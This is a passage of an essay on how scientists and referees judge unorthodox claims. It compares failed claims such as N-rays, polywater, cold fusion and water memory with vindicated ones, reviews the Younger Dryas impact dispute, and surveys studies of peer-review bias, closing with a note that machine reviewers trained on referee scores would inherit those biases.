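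By about 1988 researchers knew of more than a hundred icosahedral alloys, and Steinhardt wrote in *'Quasicrystal' Investigation Is Mounting* that two recent advances "appear to settle the issue". He had a stake in the question, but in *Icosahedral AlCuFe alloys*, Calvayrac, Quivy and colleagues (1990) reported a measurement that supported his view. After they heated and annealed the alloy, its X-ray peaks matched the ideal quasicrystal as closely as their instrument could measure. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography stopped requiring crystals to be periodic and defined them by their sharp diffraction patterns.

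## Rejected claims that were wrong

The good signs in the cases of prions and continental drift mean little if wrong claims had them too. Five famous failures are useful for a first comparison because each resembled some right claim when it first appeared: N-rays, polywater, cold fusion, water memory and Immanuel Velikovsky's theory of colliding planets. But they can't show how often wrong claims have a given feature, because they aren't typical. Most wrong claims never reach *Nature* or the evening news.

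### N-rays and X-rays

René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced in early 1903 that he had discovered a new invisible radiation, N-rays. He thought they came from many materials and made a faint spark or a spot of phosphorescent paint look slightly brighter. Physicists had found X-rays and radioactivity only a few years earlier, so another radiation was plausible. Hines counts at least 30 papers confirming the rays within a year in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. Other skilled physicists, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, saw no effect.

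The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in September 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. Wood asked the observers to say when he put his hand between the source of the N-rays and the spark, and they were never right. They believed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, with bright places less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and they went on finding the bright places in the same positions. He asked three times whether the prism's edge pointed left or right, and they were wrong every time and blamed fatigue. He also replaced a steel file, a supposed source of N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same size, and his host noticed no difference.

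Blondlot's laboratory also had photographs that showed a brighter spark with the rays than without. But the person who made them built up each image from five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand and knowing which image was which, and the spark itself varied by about 25 percent. Wood proposed that someone take a dozen photographs through two sealed screens, one containing wet paper to block the rays and the other dry paper, without knowing which screen was in place. A French magazine suggested a similar blind test in 1906, and Blondlot refused.

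Removing the prism proved that what the observers reported did not depend on it. Hines writes that this proved N-rays did not exist, but that conclusion also depended on other laboratories' failures to detect them. The French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirming report in the following years. Belief in N-rays collapsed about a year and a half after they were announced.

X-rays were just as strange as N-rays when Wilhelm Röntgen announced them in December 1895. But his photograph of the bones in his wife's hand did not depend on anyone's judgement of a faint glow, and physicists with an ordinary discharge tube were making their own pictures within weeks. A judge in 1903 could have noticed that detecting N-rays, after months of work, still required a trained observer in a dark room. This did not prove Blondlot wrong, but it made a blind test the obvious next step, and Wood's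 took about three hours.

### Polywater and quasicrystals

In 1962 the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin reported that vapour condensing in very thin glass tubes formed an unusual form of water. Boris Deryagin, a leading surface chemist in Moscow, took over the work and found a liquid that was up to 40 percent denser than water, much more viscous, and still unfrozen far below 0°C. Western chemists became interested after he lectured in England in 1966. In June 1969 an American team published infrared spectra in *Science* that matched no known substance, and concluded that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, "polywater". Theorists calculated possible structures for it, and one scientist warned in *Nature* that it might turn the oceans into polywater if it escaped.

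Critics asked why water that had been touching quartz for billions of years had not already turned into polywater, if polywater was the more stable form. This was a good objection, but chemical analysis was more direct. The tubes yielded so little polywater that few people had measured what it contained. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto reported that their samples were full of sodium, potassium, chloride and sulphate. Rousseau then collected his own sweat after a game of handball and found that its infrared spectrum closely resembled polywater's. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the strange properties. The claim had lasted 11 years, but only about four after the paper in *Science*.

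The early evidence for quasicrystals, like that for polywater, came from small, flawed samples and had a simple, ordinary explanation. Better samples strengthened the case for quasicrystals, but cleaner polywater turned out to be ordinary water. A judge reading *Science* in 1969 could not have known whether better samples would confirm polywater. But Shechtman tested the ordinary explanation at once, while the polywater researchers had published for years without a convincing analysis of their liquid. A judge should have asked for such an analysis before funding any theory of the liquid's structure.

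### Cold fusion and radium

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann, a Fellow of the Royal Society, and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had run a current through heavy water, which contains the heavy hydrogen isotope deuterium, to make the deuterium soak into a palladium rod. They measured more heat than they thought the current or any chemical reaction could supply. Within three weeks a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat and one at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. The Georgia Tech group withdrew its result a few days later because its detector had been responding to heat.

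When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always react in one of these ways, with about equal frequency:

D + D → helium-3 + neutron

D + D → tritium + proton

Each fusion releases about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. Half of them release a neutron, which gives about 860 billion neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 a second. At 860 billion a second, anyone standing beside the jar would have received a fatal dose of radiation.

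Fleischmann and Pons knew they had detected too few neutrons for ordinary fusion to explain the heat, and suggested that an unknown nuclear process was producing most of it. The missing neutrons therefore ruled out ordinary fusion but not this unknown process. But careful groups at Caltech and at Harwell in England found no excess heat, and physicists at MIT showed that the gamma-ray peak offered as a sign of neutrons had the wrong shape. By November 1989 a panel of the US Department of Energy had judged the evidence unpersuasive, although it favoured modest funding for some well-designed experiments. A team funded by Google tried again and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect.

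An earlier claim of unexplained heat from a metal had been correct. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that radium gives off enough heat every hour to melt more than its own weight of ice, with no sign of running down. Lord Kelvin still disputed in 1906 that radium's atoms were breaking up, but by 1904 Ernest Rutherford and Howard Barnes had drawn off the radioactive gas that radium produces and found that most of the heat went with it and faded as its radioactivity faded. In the Utah cold fusion cells, the heat and the radiation were mismatched by a factor of millions. In April 1989 a judge had no reason to believe in cold fusion, but did have reason to support a few months of work on it, because the test was cheap and the potential benefit enormous.

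### Water memory and scrapie

In June 1988, *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and co-authors in France, Israel, Italy and Canada. Certain white blood cells stop taking up a stain when a particular antibody triggers them. Benveniste's team reported the same change after diluting the antibody tenfold as many as 120 times. A millilitre containing one milligram of antibody holds about 4 × 10¹⁵ molecules, so after 16 of these dilutions probably none are left. The team suggested that the water had somehow kept an imprint of the antibody.

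*Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, printed the paper with a note of reservation, on condition that he could inspect the work. He visited the laboratory in July with Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific misconduct, and the magician James Randi. The experiment worked when the staff knew what each tube held. The visitors then had the tubes coded and kept the code in an envelope taped to the ceiling. The effect disappeared in three blinded runs. Their report came out four weeks after the paper.

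Benveniste objected that three bad days in front of a magician could not outweigh years of results. His complaint about the circumstances had some merit, but the unblinded runs had succeeded with the same magician present. In 1993 a group at University College London also found no effect at high dilutions, though it could not explain all the variation in its cell counts.

Scrapie researchers had also reported biological activity in material that seemed to lack the necessary molecule. But when they diluted infected brain, animals fell ill later, and with enough dilution they stayed healthy, as they would with a real substance. Benveniste's effect rose and fell in waves as the dilution increased. Those waves were visible in the original paper and should have suggested that the counts reflected something other than the antibody. Benveniste's staff also had to count faintly stained cells under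 a microscope, which takes more judgement than telling whether a mouse has died.

### Velikovsky's Venus and the Alvarez asteroid

Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, published *Worlds in Collision* in 1950 as a popular book. He argued from myths and ancient texts that Jupiter had thrown out a giant comet, which swept past the Earth around 1500 BC, caused the plagues of Exodus and eventually became Venus. Astronomers knew of nothing that could eject a planet from Jupiter or settle it into a nearly circular orbit so quickly, and they rejected the book at once.

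Two of Velikovsky's predictions then came true. He had said that Venus must be hot because it was young, and in a 1953 lecture he had suggested that Jupiter emits radio noise. Bernard Burke and Kenneth Franklin detected radio bursts from Jupiter by accident in 1955. Radio measurements from 1956 on, and the Mariner 2 probe in 1962, indicated that the surface temperature of Venus is hundreds of degrees. The physicist Valentine Bargmann and the astronomer Lloyd Motz wrote to *Science* that Velikovsky deserved credit for both predictions, although they disagreed with his theory.

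A prediction helps a theory only if the result would be surprising otherwise. Velikovsky said Venus would be hot but gave no temperature, and the astronomer Rupert Wildt had already argued in 1940 that carbon dioxide would trap enough heat to make the planet hotter than boiling water. Wildt's explanation turned out to be right. Velikovsky also expected Venus to be cooling and its atmosphere to be rich in hydrocarbons, and neither is true. Jupiter's radio noise comes from charged particles in its magnetic field, which would be there whether or not Jupiter had ever thrown out a planet. To use invented figures, if the odds on Velikovsky's theory had been one to a million and each success was three times likelier if he was right, the two successes together would raise the odds to nine to a million. Greenland's ice has yearly layers covering the whole period, and they show no trace of the worldwide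 catastrophes he described.

In 1980 the Nobel-winning physicist Luis Alvarez and three colleagues also told specialists in another field that a catastrophe from space explained their evidence. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in some meteorites. The team found about 30 times the usual amount in a thin layer of Italian clay from the time the dinosaurs died out, and 160 times in Denmark. From these amounts they calculated that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth. Other laboratories knew which layer to sample and what to measure. They found iridium at dozens of sites, and then quartz with damage that in nature only an impact causes. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

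Dutch, in *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 4*, finds it hard to blame geologists who put meteor impacts and continental drift on the same level as Velikovsky's ideas. He writes that theories that explain everything are "cheaper than dirt in science" and that the good ones also began as speculation with weak support. This defence is fair for the early decades of both ideas but not for the Alvarez paper, which had measurements that anybody could check.

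### Credentials and grievances

Credentials would have misled a judge in these cases. Blondlot in 1903, Deryagin in 1962 and Fleischmann in 1989 were at least as distinguished as Marshall was in 1984, yet only Marshall was right. Pauling, the most decorated scientist in the quasicrystal dispute, was also wrong. Journal prestige would not have helped either, since *Nature* published Benveniste's paper and rejected Morley's. Early confirmations are weaker evidence than their number suggests when they all rely on the same fallible method, as they did with N-rays and polywater.

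Proponents of wrong claims also complained of persecution, sometimes with reason. Benveniste compared his treatment to the Salem witch trials. The Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger resigned from the American Physical Society after its journal rejected his theoretical work on cold fusion, and he called the reviewing censorship. Pressure from some astronomers led Macmillan, which sold textbooks to universities, to give up Velikovsky's bestseller. His critics behaved badly, but their conduct is not evidence for his claim about the origin of Venus.

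### The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis

The five claims above are settled, but the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis is still disputed, and its supporters say it is being treated as continental drift once was. The Younger Dryas was a sudden return to near-glacial cold that began about 12,900 years ago and lasted some 1,200 years. The usual explanation is that meltwater from the North American ice sheet disrupted Atlantic circulation. In 2007 Richard Firestone and colleagues proposed that a comet had hit the Earth or exploded above it, contributing to the cooling, the extinction of mammoths and other large animals, and the end of the Clovis culture, known for its fluted stone spear points. They reported tiny magnetic spheres, microscopic diamonds, iridium, soot and other possible traces of an impact in sediment from the start of the cold period.

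Critics soon answered with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* says that people usually invoke the maxim without explaining it. Under Bayes' rule, the maxim means that a claim with low prior odds needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Magnetic spheres alone have a low ratio, because they also come from industry and the ordinary fall of meteoritic dust. A sharp peak in their numbers at the same date in many places would have a much higher ratio, so the argument is mostly about whether such peaks exist.

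In *Premature rejection in science: The case of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis*, the geologist James Lawrence Powell (2022) argues that scientists believed faulty early reports of failed replication. He says that one team missed the right layer or made fatal errors of procedure, and that another sampled the wrong place in Arlington Canyon, on an island off California. By his count, researchers had reported markers at 56 sites. He concedes that nobody had found a crater of the right age or corroborated the reports of shocked quartz. He mentioned one candidate crater, under Greenland's Hiawatha Glacier, but later in 2022 geologists dated it to about 58 million years ago.

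The critics' fullest case is *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis* (2023), by the geologist Vance Holliday and colleagues, who say the hypothesis's supporters have never settled on one consistent scenario. They answer later objections in *Table 1. Criticisms in Sweatman et al. (2024) and Our Replies*. On Arlington Canyon, they admit that a mix-up between two map grids first sent them to a different spot, but say photographs show both teams later worked at the same outcrop. They add that nobody has sampled a continuous record thousands of years long at close intervals, so a peak at 12,800 years ago might be one of many.

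*A Blind Test of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis* (2016) describes a small test of this kind. Critics sent matching samples from Lubbock Lake in Texas to two laboratories. One laboratory found few or no spheres or diamonds at the supposed impact layer but a great many in a sample more than a thousand years younger. One site cannot refute a hypothesis about half the world, but this result is what we would expect if the critics' objection were correct.

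The extinctions are a weaker part of the case for an impact. Powell stresses that at some sites, a dark layer from the start of the cold period lies directly over the bones of animals that are never found above it. Holliday's group replies that only about half of North America's lost large species are known to have survived until near that time, and that South American extinctions continued for thousands of years. If those dates are right, a single catastrophe cannot explain most of the losses, though it might have killed the last members of some species.

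### Platinum in the ice

Powell's best evidence is a spike of platinum in Greenland ice, laid down over about 20 years. It changed the mind of Wallace Broecker, who had developed the meltwater explanation. Powell quotes him as concluding that an impact set off the cooling, though not that it killed the mammoths. The critic Mark Boslough is therefore wrong to write, in *The Fringe Roots of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis*, that no expert in a related field has ever accepted the hypothesis. But Michail Petaev, who led the team that found the platinum, later joined the critics as a co-author of Holliday, Daulton and colleagues' *Rebuttal of Sweatman, Powell, and West's "Rejection of Holliday et al."*, which finds no support for a cosmic catastrophe.

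*Timing and structure of the Younger Dryas event* (Cheng et al., 2020) dates the start of the cooling to about 12,870 years ago and the platinum to about 12,820. If these dates are right, the platinum came too late to mark the cause. Supporters reply that the dates are not accurate enough to separate two events 50 years apart. Critics answer that the platinum lies partway through a gradual rise in dust in the same ice core, a comparison that needs no outside dates.

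Volcanic eruptions, a rival explanation, have since gained some support. Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues (2026), in *Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset*, measured osmium in pond sediments in Florida. The ratio of two osmium isotopes fell from its usual 0.72 to 0.51 at the start of the cold period. Meteorites and volcanic gases can both lower the ratio, but the accompanying metals matched volcanic gas better. Ice cores also record a cluster of large eruptions at about the same time. But the sediments do not show that eruptions caused the cooling, and their date for its start, 12,820 years ago give or take 50, is too imprecise to establish the order of events. The same paper puts the platinum 50 years before the cooling, whereas Cheng's group found that it came after. If the paper is right, the platinum would be easier to reconcile with an impact, although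 the delay would still need an explanation.

In September 2025 supporters reported shocked quartz from three American sites, which would have filled the largest gap Powell had conceded. *PLOS One* retracted the paper five months later. According to its *Retraction* (2026), the authors had left out some available radiocarbon dates and had not sampled the whole section, so similar spikes might lie at other depths. A second *PLOS One* *Retraction* (2026) concerned sediments from Baffin Bay, in which supposed fragments of impact spheres turned out to be plankton shells. Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both papers, told Retraction Watch, in *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions*, that "the core issue is procedural". That is hard to accept for the sampling, because identifying a spike requires knowing the levels above and below it.

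### Drift as a precedent

Powell cites continental drift, meteorite craters and global warming as warnings against dismissing the impact hypothesis. In *Data vs. Derision* (2024) he adds that ridicule has sometimes led scientists to reject good ideas too early. Both points are true, but they don't make an impact more likely. Supporters of cold fusion could have cited continental drift just as accurately. These precedents are a reason to keep testing an unpopular idea, and Powell uses them that way when he says that encouraging research is better than condemning a hypothesis early. They don't support his further suggestion that the impact hypothesis may already deserve to be called a theory.

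The comparison with drift also fails on an important point. Schuchert and other opponents of drift accepted that glacial deposits and fossils matched across the Atlantic, but disputed the explanation. In the Younger Dryas dispute, the two sides disagree about whether the markers are there, how old they are and whether other layers contain just as many. Drift's supporters therefore had better-established evidence to explain in 1926 than supporters of the impact hypothesis have now. Neither side of the Younger Dryas dispute has changed its position much. Moore, Powell and colleagues, in *Holliday et al. (2023): Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence*, accuse the hypothesis's critics of repeatedly misdescribing the studies they attack.

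A fair judge today should doubt that a comet caused the extinctions and ended the Clovis culture, and should regard a smaller explosion in the atmosphere as possible but unproved. The missing crater does not rule out such an explosion, because it need not leave one. Supporters cannot show that the platinum came from space or that it arrived when the cooling began, and no one has established what started the cooling.

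The two sides could settle the question of the markers with long, continuous cores if they agreed on the dating in advance and counted spheres in coded samples without knowing their depth. Wood proposed much the same thing for N-rays in 1904, when he asked why the physicists who saw them and those who didn't could not run a series of experiments together.

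## Large samples and experiments on human referees

Continental drift and cold fusion are famous because their histories are unusual, so they cannot show how often referees misjudge a paper. To find out, researchers have studied large samples of papers and run experiments that give referees the same evidence with one detail changed.

### What three medical journals turned away

Journals seldom let outsiders see the papers they reject, but Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, had access to 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62 of them. In all, 808 were eventually published, and Siler's team counted how often later papers cited each one.

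On average, the papers the journals accepted drew more citations than those that appeared elsewhere, and manuscripts that editors rejected without sending them to referees (desk rejection) drew the fewest. Clancy's review of such studies, *What does peer review know?*, reports that better referee scores were only weakly associated with more citations among 89 manuscripts rejected after review. Among 40 accepted manuscripts, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance.

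The journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them at the desk. Random selection would have done about as badly. If the journals had picked their 62 papers at random from the 808, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and about a third of the time they would have accepted none. They did accept the fifteenth most cited. Most manuscripts were also rejected at the desk. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* gives the figure as 722 of the 1,008, or about ten in every 14. The editors were apparently unable to recognise the most influential papers, rather than prejudiced against them.

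Some of the 14 rejections may not have been mistakes. Fiona Godlee, who then edited the *British Medical Journal*, pointed out that an excellent biotechnology study might fall outside a clinical journal's subject. The delays were also short, since every highly cited paper found another journal within 500 days.

Desk rejection probably depends a good deal on which editor screens the submission. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes research in which several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly, mostly because they differed over novelty and likely interest.

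### Ten thousand ecology papers

In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) surveyed authors who had published in 146 ecology journals and got usable submission histories for 10,580 papers. About 65 percent of the papers had appeared in the first journal their authors tried. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar standing drew 16 percent fewer citations than papers sent there first. Paine and Fox, who both edit a journal in the sample, conclude that journals are effective judges of impact.

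They count a rejection as a mistake if the paper then moved to a less prominent journal and beat the median paper of the journal that had refused it. Only 3.8 percent did. Papers in less prominent journals have fewer readers, so this figure probably understates the mistakes. They also found that 9.2 percent of rejected papers reached the top tenth of the journal that finally published them, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. Rejection therefore predicted a somewhat weaker paper on average, but barely predicted whether the paper would stand out in its new journal.

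Referees of grant proposals are also better at predicting average results than at identifying exceptional projects. Clancy describes a study of more than 100,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which the best-scored proposals were about twice as likely as those at the tenth percentile to produce a paper in the most cited 0.1%. He had expected accurate reviewing to produce a much bigger difference.

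### Papers that slept

A paper can also get into print and then wait decades for readers. Researchers who study citations call such a paper a sleeping beauty. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored more than 22 million papers for how long each one slept and how sharply it woke. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and added up how far the paper fell below that line:

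*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the paper's most-cited year. A paper that nobody cites until year 10, when it gets 20 citations, scores 90. If the 20 citations arrive in year 2, it scores only 10.

The scores ran from low to very high with no gap between sleeping beauties and other papers, so how rare sleeping beauties are depends on the cutoff. Using fixed thresholds, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) finds that, of papers with few or no citations in their first five years, about one in a thousand later starts to be cited often.

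Nobody had disputed most of these papers, so they provide little evidence about rejected claims. The second paper on Ke's list, a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, began to attract many citations in 2007, after physicists had become interested in graphene. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points was rarely cited for a century before it became a standard reference for a method of simplifying data. About 80 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other fields, where researchers had later found a use for them. A judge in 1958 could hardly have foreseen the recipe's later use from the evidence for it.

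One paper in the top 15 did make a heterodox claim. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Citations to the paper began to rise sharply in 1994. By then experiments had ruled out the kind of theory that Einstein hoped would complete quantum mechanics, and physicists were citing the paper largely for entanglement, the strange effect that the three had used to argue against quantum mechanics. Anyone judging by citation counts would class the paper as vindicated, although its main conclusion did not survive in the form they intended.

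### Darwin's older colleagues and the deaths of stars

In *Planck's Principle*, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. If he was right, a judge could discount the objections of older scientists. The study covered 67 British scientists who were working when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and recorded whether and when each accepted that species evolve. Those who had accepted it by 1869 were about 40 on average in 1859, and those who still rejected it were about 48, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

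The age difference is real but a poor guide to any one person. The sample was small and covered only scientists who had left a record of their opinion. The finding also concerned acceptance of evolution, not of natural selection, which many of the same scientists continued to doubt. In 1988, Peter Messeri found the opposite pattern for plate tectonics, which older geologists adopted sooner than younger ones.

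In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) asked what happens to a research area when its leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and the 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had recently published. They matched these subfields with 31,142 others whose leading scientists had lived. They measured the effect of a death as the difference between the change in a subfield that lost a leading scientist and the change in its matches over the same years.

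After a star scientist died, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The growth came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number that ended up in the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

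Few of the stars held official positions that would have let them block outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a famous person.

The study by Azoulay and colleagues is good evidence that eminent scientists affect who enters a field, but much weaker evidence for Planck's remark, because newcomers could enter without contradicting the star. Azoulay and colleagues checked this with the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or along with them. The newcomers' papers did not radically disrupt their subfields. The newcomers also kept to mainstream topics, though they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

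Other large samples do link youth with new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. Steimer's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study in *Science* which finds that young scientists more often displace established ideas, while older ones are better at connecting existing work. Pittwire (2026) illustrates the change with Einstein's late campaign against quantum mechanics. But a new idea can be wrong, and a wrong paper can displace its predecessors for years. If younger scientists propose more new ideas, both right and wrong, a judge can learn very little from their age about whether a particular idea is right.

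### The wrong claims nobody counted

Citations measure use, and people use papers for many reasons. *The Lancet*, one of the journals in Siler's study, published Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The paper was wrong and the journal retracted it in 2010, but it has thousands of citations, many from papers refuting it. In a study like Siler's, the decision to publish it would count as very good editorial judgement.

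These samples also don't show how often referees were right to reject a heterodox claim. About 200 of the manuscripts in Siler's study either vanished or changed so much that nobody could match them to a later paper. Some of them may have reported medical findings that were as mistaken as the discovery of N-rays in physics. Paine and Fox could survey only authors whose papers had eventually appeared, and only about a quarter of those they contacted replied. Ke's sample leaves out papers that nobody ever cited, and those must include many wrong claims.

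Suppose a journal rejected ten heterodox papers that turned out to be right. If it also rejected 20 that were wrong, its editors should probably take more risks. If it rejected 2,000 wrong ones, they may have been doing an excellent job. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to take all the submissions from one period, mark those that contradicted what specialists then believed, and find out years later which were true. None of these studies did that, and citation counts can't replace finding out which papers were true.

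### One method, several results

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by inventing the paper. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 referees of a behavioural psychology journal a manuscript about whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it. Most of the referees could be expected to believe that rewards work. Every version of the manuscript described the same procedure, but the results supported that belief, contradicted it, were mixed or were left out.

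Referees who saw results that supported their views gave the methods an average of 4.2 on a scale that ran up to 6, while those who saw the opposite results gave the same methods 2.4. Their average ratings of whether the paper deserved publication were 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. About 71 percent of the referees with unwelcome results noticed an inconsistency that Mahoney had accidentally left in the manuscript, compared with 25 percent of those with welcome results. Each group was small and all the referees came from one school of psychology, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the differences. Referees who saw the same results also agreed poorly with one another.

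In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler (1993) gave science graduate students background information that led them to believe one side of an invented dispute, then asked them to rate studies supporting either side. He also asked parapsychologists and sceptics to rate studies of extrasensory perception. In both experiments, people rated a study as better when its result agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, this effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

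Koehler also found that the effect was larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for narrow ones, such as whether the researchers had properly randomised the subjects. The answer to a narrow question is in the text, so a referee's opinion of the conclusion influences the judgement less.

### A homeopathic remedy and a Nobel laureate

For *A Randomized Controlled Study of Reviewer Bias Against an Unconventional Therapy* (2000), Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow wrote two versions of a short report of an obesity trial, with the same results but a different remedy, one conventional and one homeopathic. They randomly assigned one version to each of 398 referees, who did not know they were in an experiment. Only 141 returned usable forms. The odds of a favourable rating for importance were three times as high for the conventional version, but the 95 percent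 confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the true effect could have been tiny or very large. On a separate 100-point scale, the median was 67 for the conventional version and 57 for the homeopathic one. Resch and colleagues thought the bias was probably too small to keep good unconventional papers out of print.

An author's name can have a larger effect than that. In *Nobel and Novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior researcher. Of those invited, 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. The main comparison used referees who had accepted an invitation that named nobody, so that the name couldn't influence who agreed to review.

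| Author shown | Referees who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

This is a very large difference for an identical text. The result comes from one paper in one field, and few authors are as famous as Smith, so the gap between an ordinary professor and a student is probably smaller. An author's good record is some reason to expect a good paper, but these referees could judge the paper itself, and N-rays and Pauling's twins show that famous scientists can be wrong.

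In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) studied grant proposals, where the question is whether to pursue an idea. They ran a real competition for diabetes research at a leading American medical school. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 of the 150 proposals without knowing who had written them, which gave 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

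Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. A proposal that was one standard deviation more novel ranked about 4.5 percentiles lower. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the researchers assigned evaluators at random, this is good evidence that expertise itself makes people stricter. The evidence on novelty is weaker, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, and the unusual ones may have been worse in ways that keywords don't capture. A proposal can also combine keywords in a new way without contradicting anything that specialists believe.

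### Bias or a justified prior

Marking down a surprising result may not be a mistake. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* acknowledges that conservatism among referees can keep errors out of the literature as well as hold back progress. Koehler used Bayes' rule to make the argument more precise, and concluded that the pattern he had found might be defensible.

An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all studies are good and reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the other half are poor and do no better than a coin toss. A referee thinks a certain claim has a 5 percent chance of being true, and a study then reports that it is true. A good study would report this 14 percent of the time:

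0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

A good study would have a 14 percent chance of reporting that the claim is true, and a poor study would have a 50 percent chance. So when this study reports that the claim is true, the chance that the study is good drops from 50 percent to 0.14/0.64, or 22 percent. If it had reported that the claim was false, the chance would have risen to 63 percent. A referee who suspects a surprising study of hidden flaws is therefore reasoning correctly, even before reading its methods.

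The referee would then be wrong to apply the same suspicion again. One surprising study should raise the claim's probability from 5 to 11 percent, and that figure already allows for an even chance that the study is poor. If the referee first lowers the chance that the study is good from 50 to 22 percent because its result is surprising, and then updates on it, the claim rises only to 7 percent. After four independent studies with the same surprising result, the claim's probability should be 61 percent, but a referee who discounts each study twice will put it at only 22 percent. A whole field could keep dismissing a true claim in this way, even though each dismissal looked reasonable.

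A referee who doubts a result can reasonably suspect flaws that the paper does not show, but those doubts don't change the procedures it describes. Mahoney's referees were rating methods described in the paper, so most of the gap between 4.2 and 2.4 looks like bias. Checking a surprising paper more carefully also makes sense when time is short. But Mahoney's referees found the same slip nearly three times as often in the unwelcome version, so a longer list of errors may only mean that somebody looked harder.

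The prior also needs good evidence behind it. Doubts about homeopathy are well supported, since many of its remedies are as dilute as Benveniste's antibody. A referee was justified in thinking the homeopathic trial less likely to be right, and the fairly small drop in scores that Resch found may even have been too small. But the belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach rested heavily on Palmer's study, which had used the wrong stain. An expert gastroenterologist in 1983 could sincerely have held that belief with much more confidence than the evidence justified.

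A low prior is also a better reason to withhold acceptance than to refuse a grant, so Boudreau's evaluators may have judged the proposals' odds correctly but still been wrong about funding them.

Referees can be right to reject a paper whose claim is true. In the 1960s, Lynn Margulis proposed that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, which biologists now accept. About fifteen journals turned her paper down. She later said, in a passage that Nintil quotes, that it was flawed and that "it was too new and nobody could evaluate it". Its flaws gave the journals good reason to ask for a better paper, and they also had reason to find other referees because it was hard to evaluate.

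### Referees as teachers of machines

Developers can train a machine judge on past reviews by rewarding it for predicting human referees' scores. A machine trained on reviews like those in Mahoney's experiment would be rewarded for giving unwelcome results a lower mark for method. It would probably also learn to justify the mark by criticizing the procedure, because the referees did.

Hiding authors' names from the machine would not fully solve the problem that Huber found. If the referees who wrote the training reviews knew the names, their scores already favor famous authors, and the machine could learn to reward whatever those authors tend to have in common, such as expensive equipment or fashionable topics. This could happen even if the language model had picked up no preference for prestige elsewhere. Training on reviews whose referees did not know the names would help with this, but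 not with the bias against unwelcome results, because a referee has to read the results.

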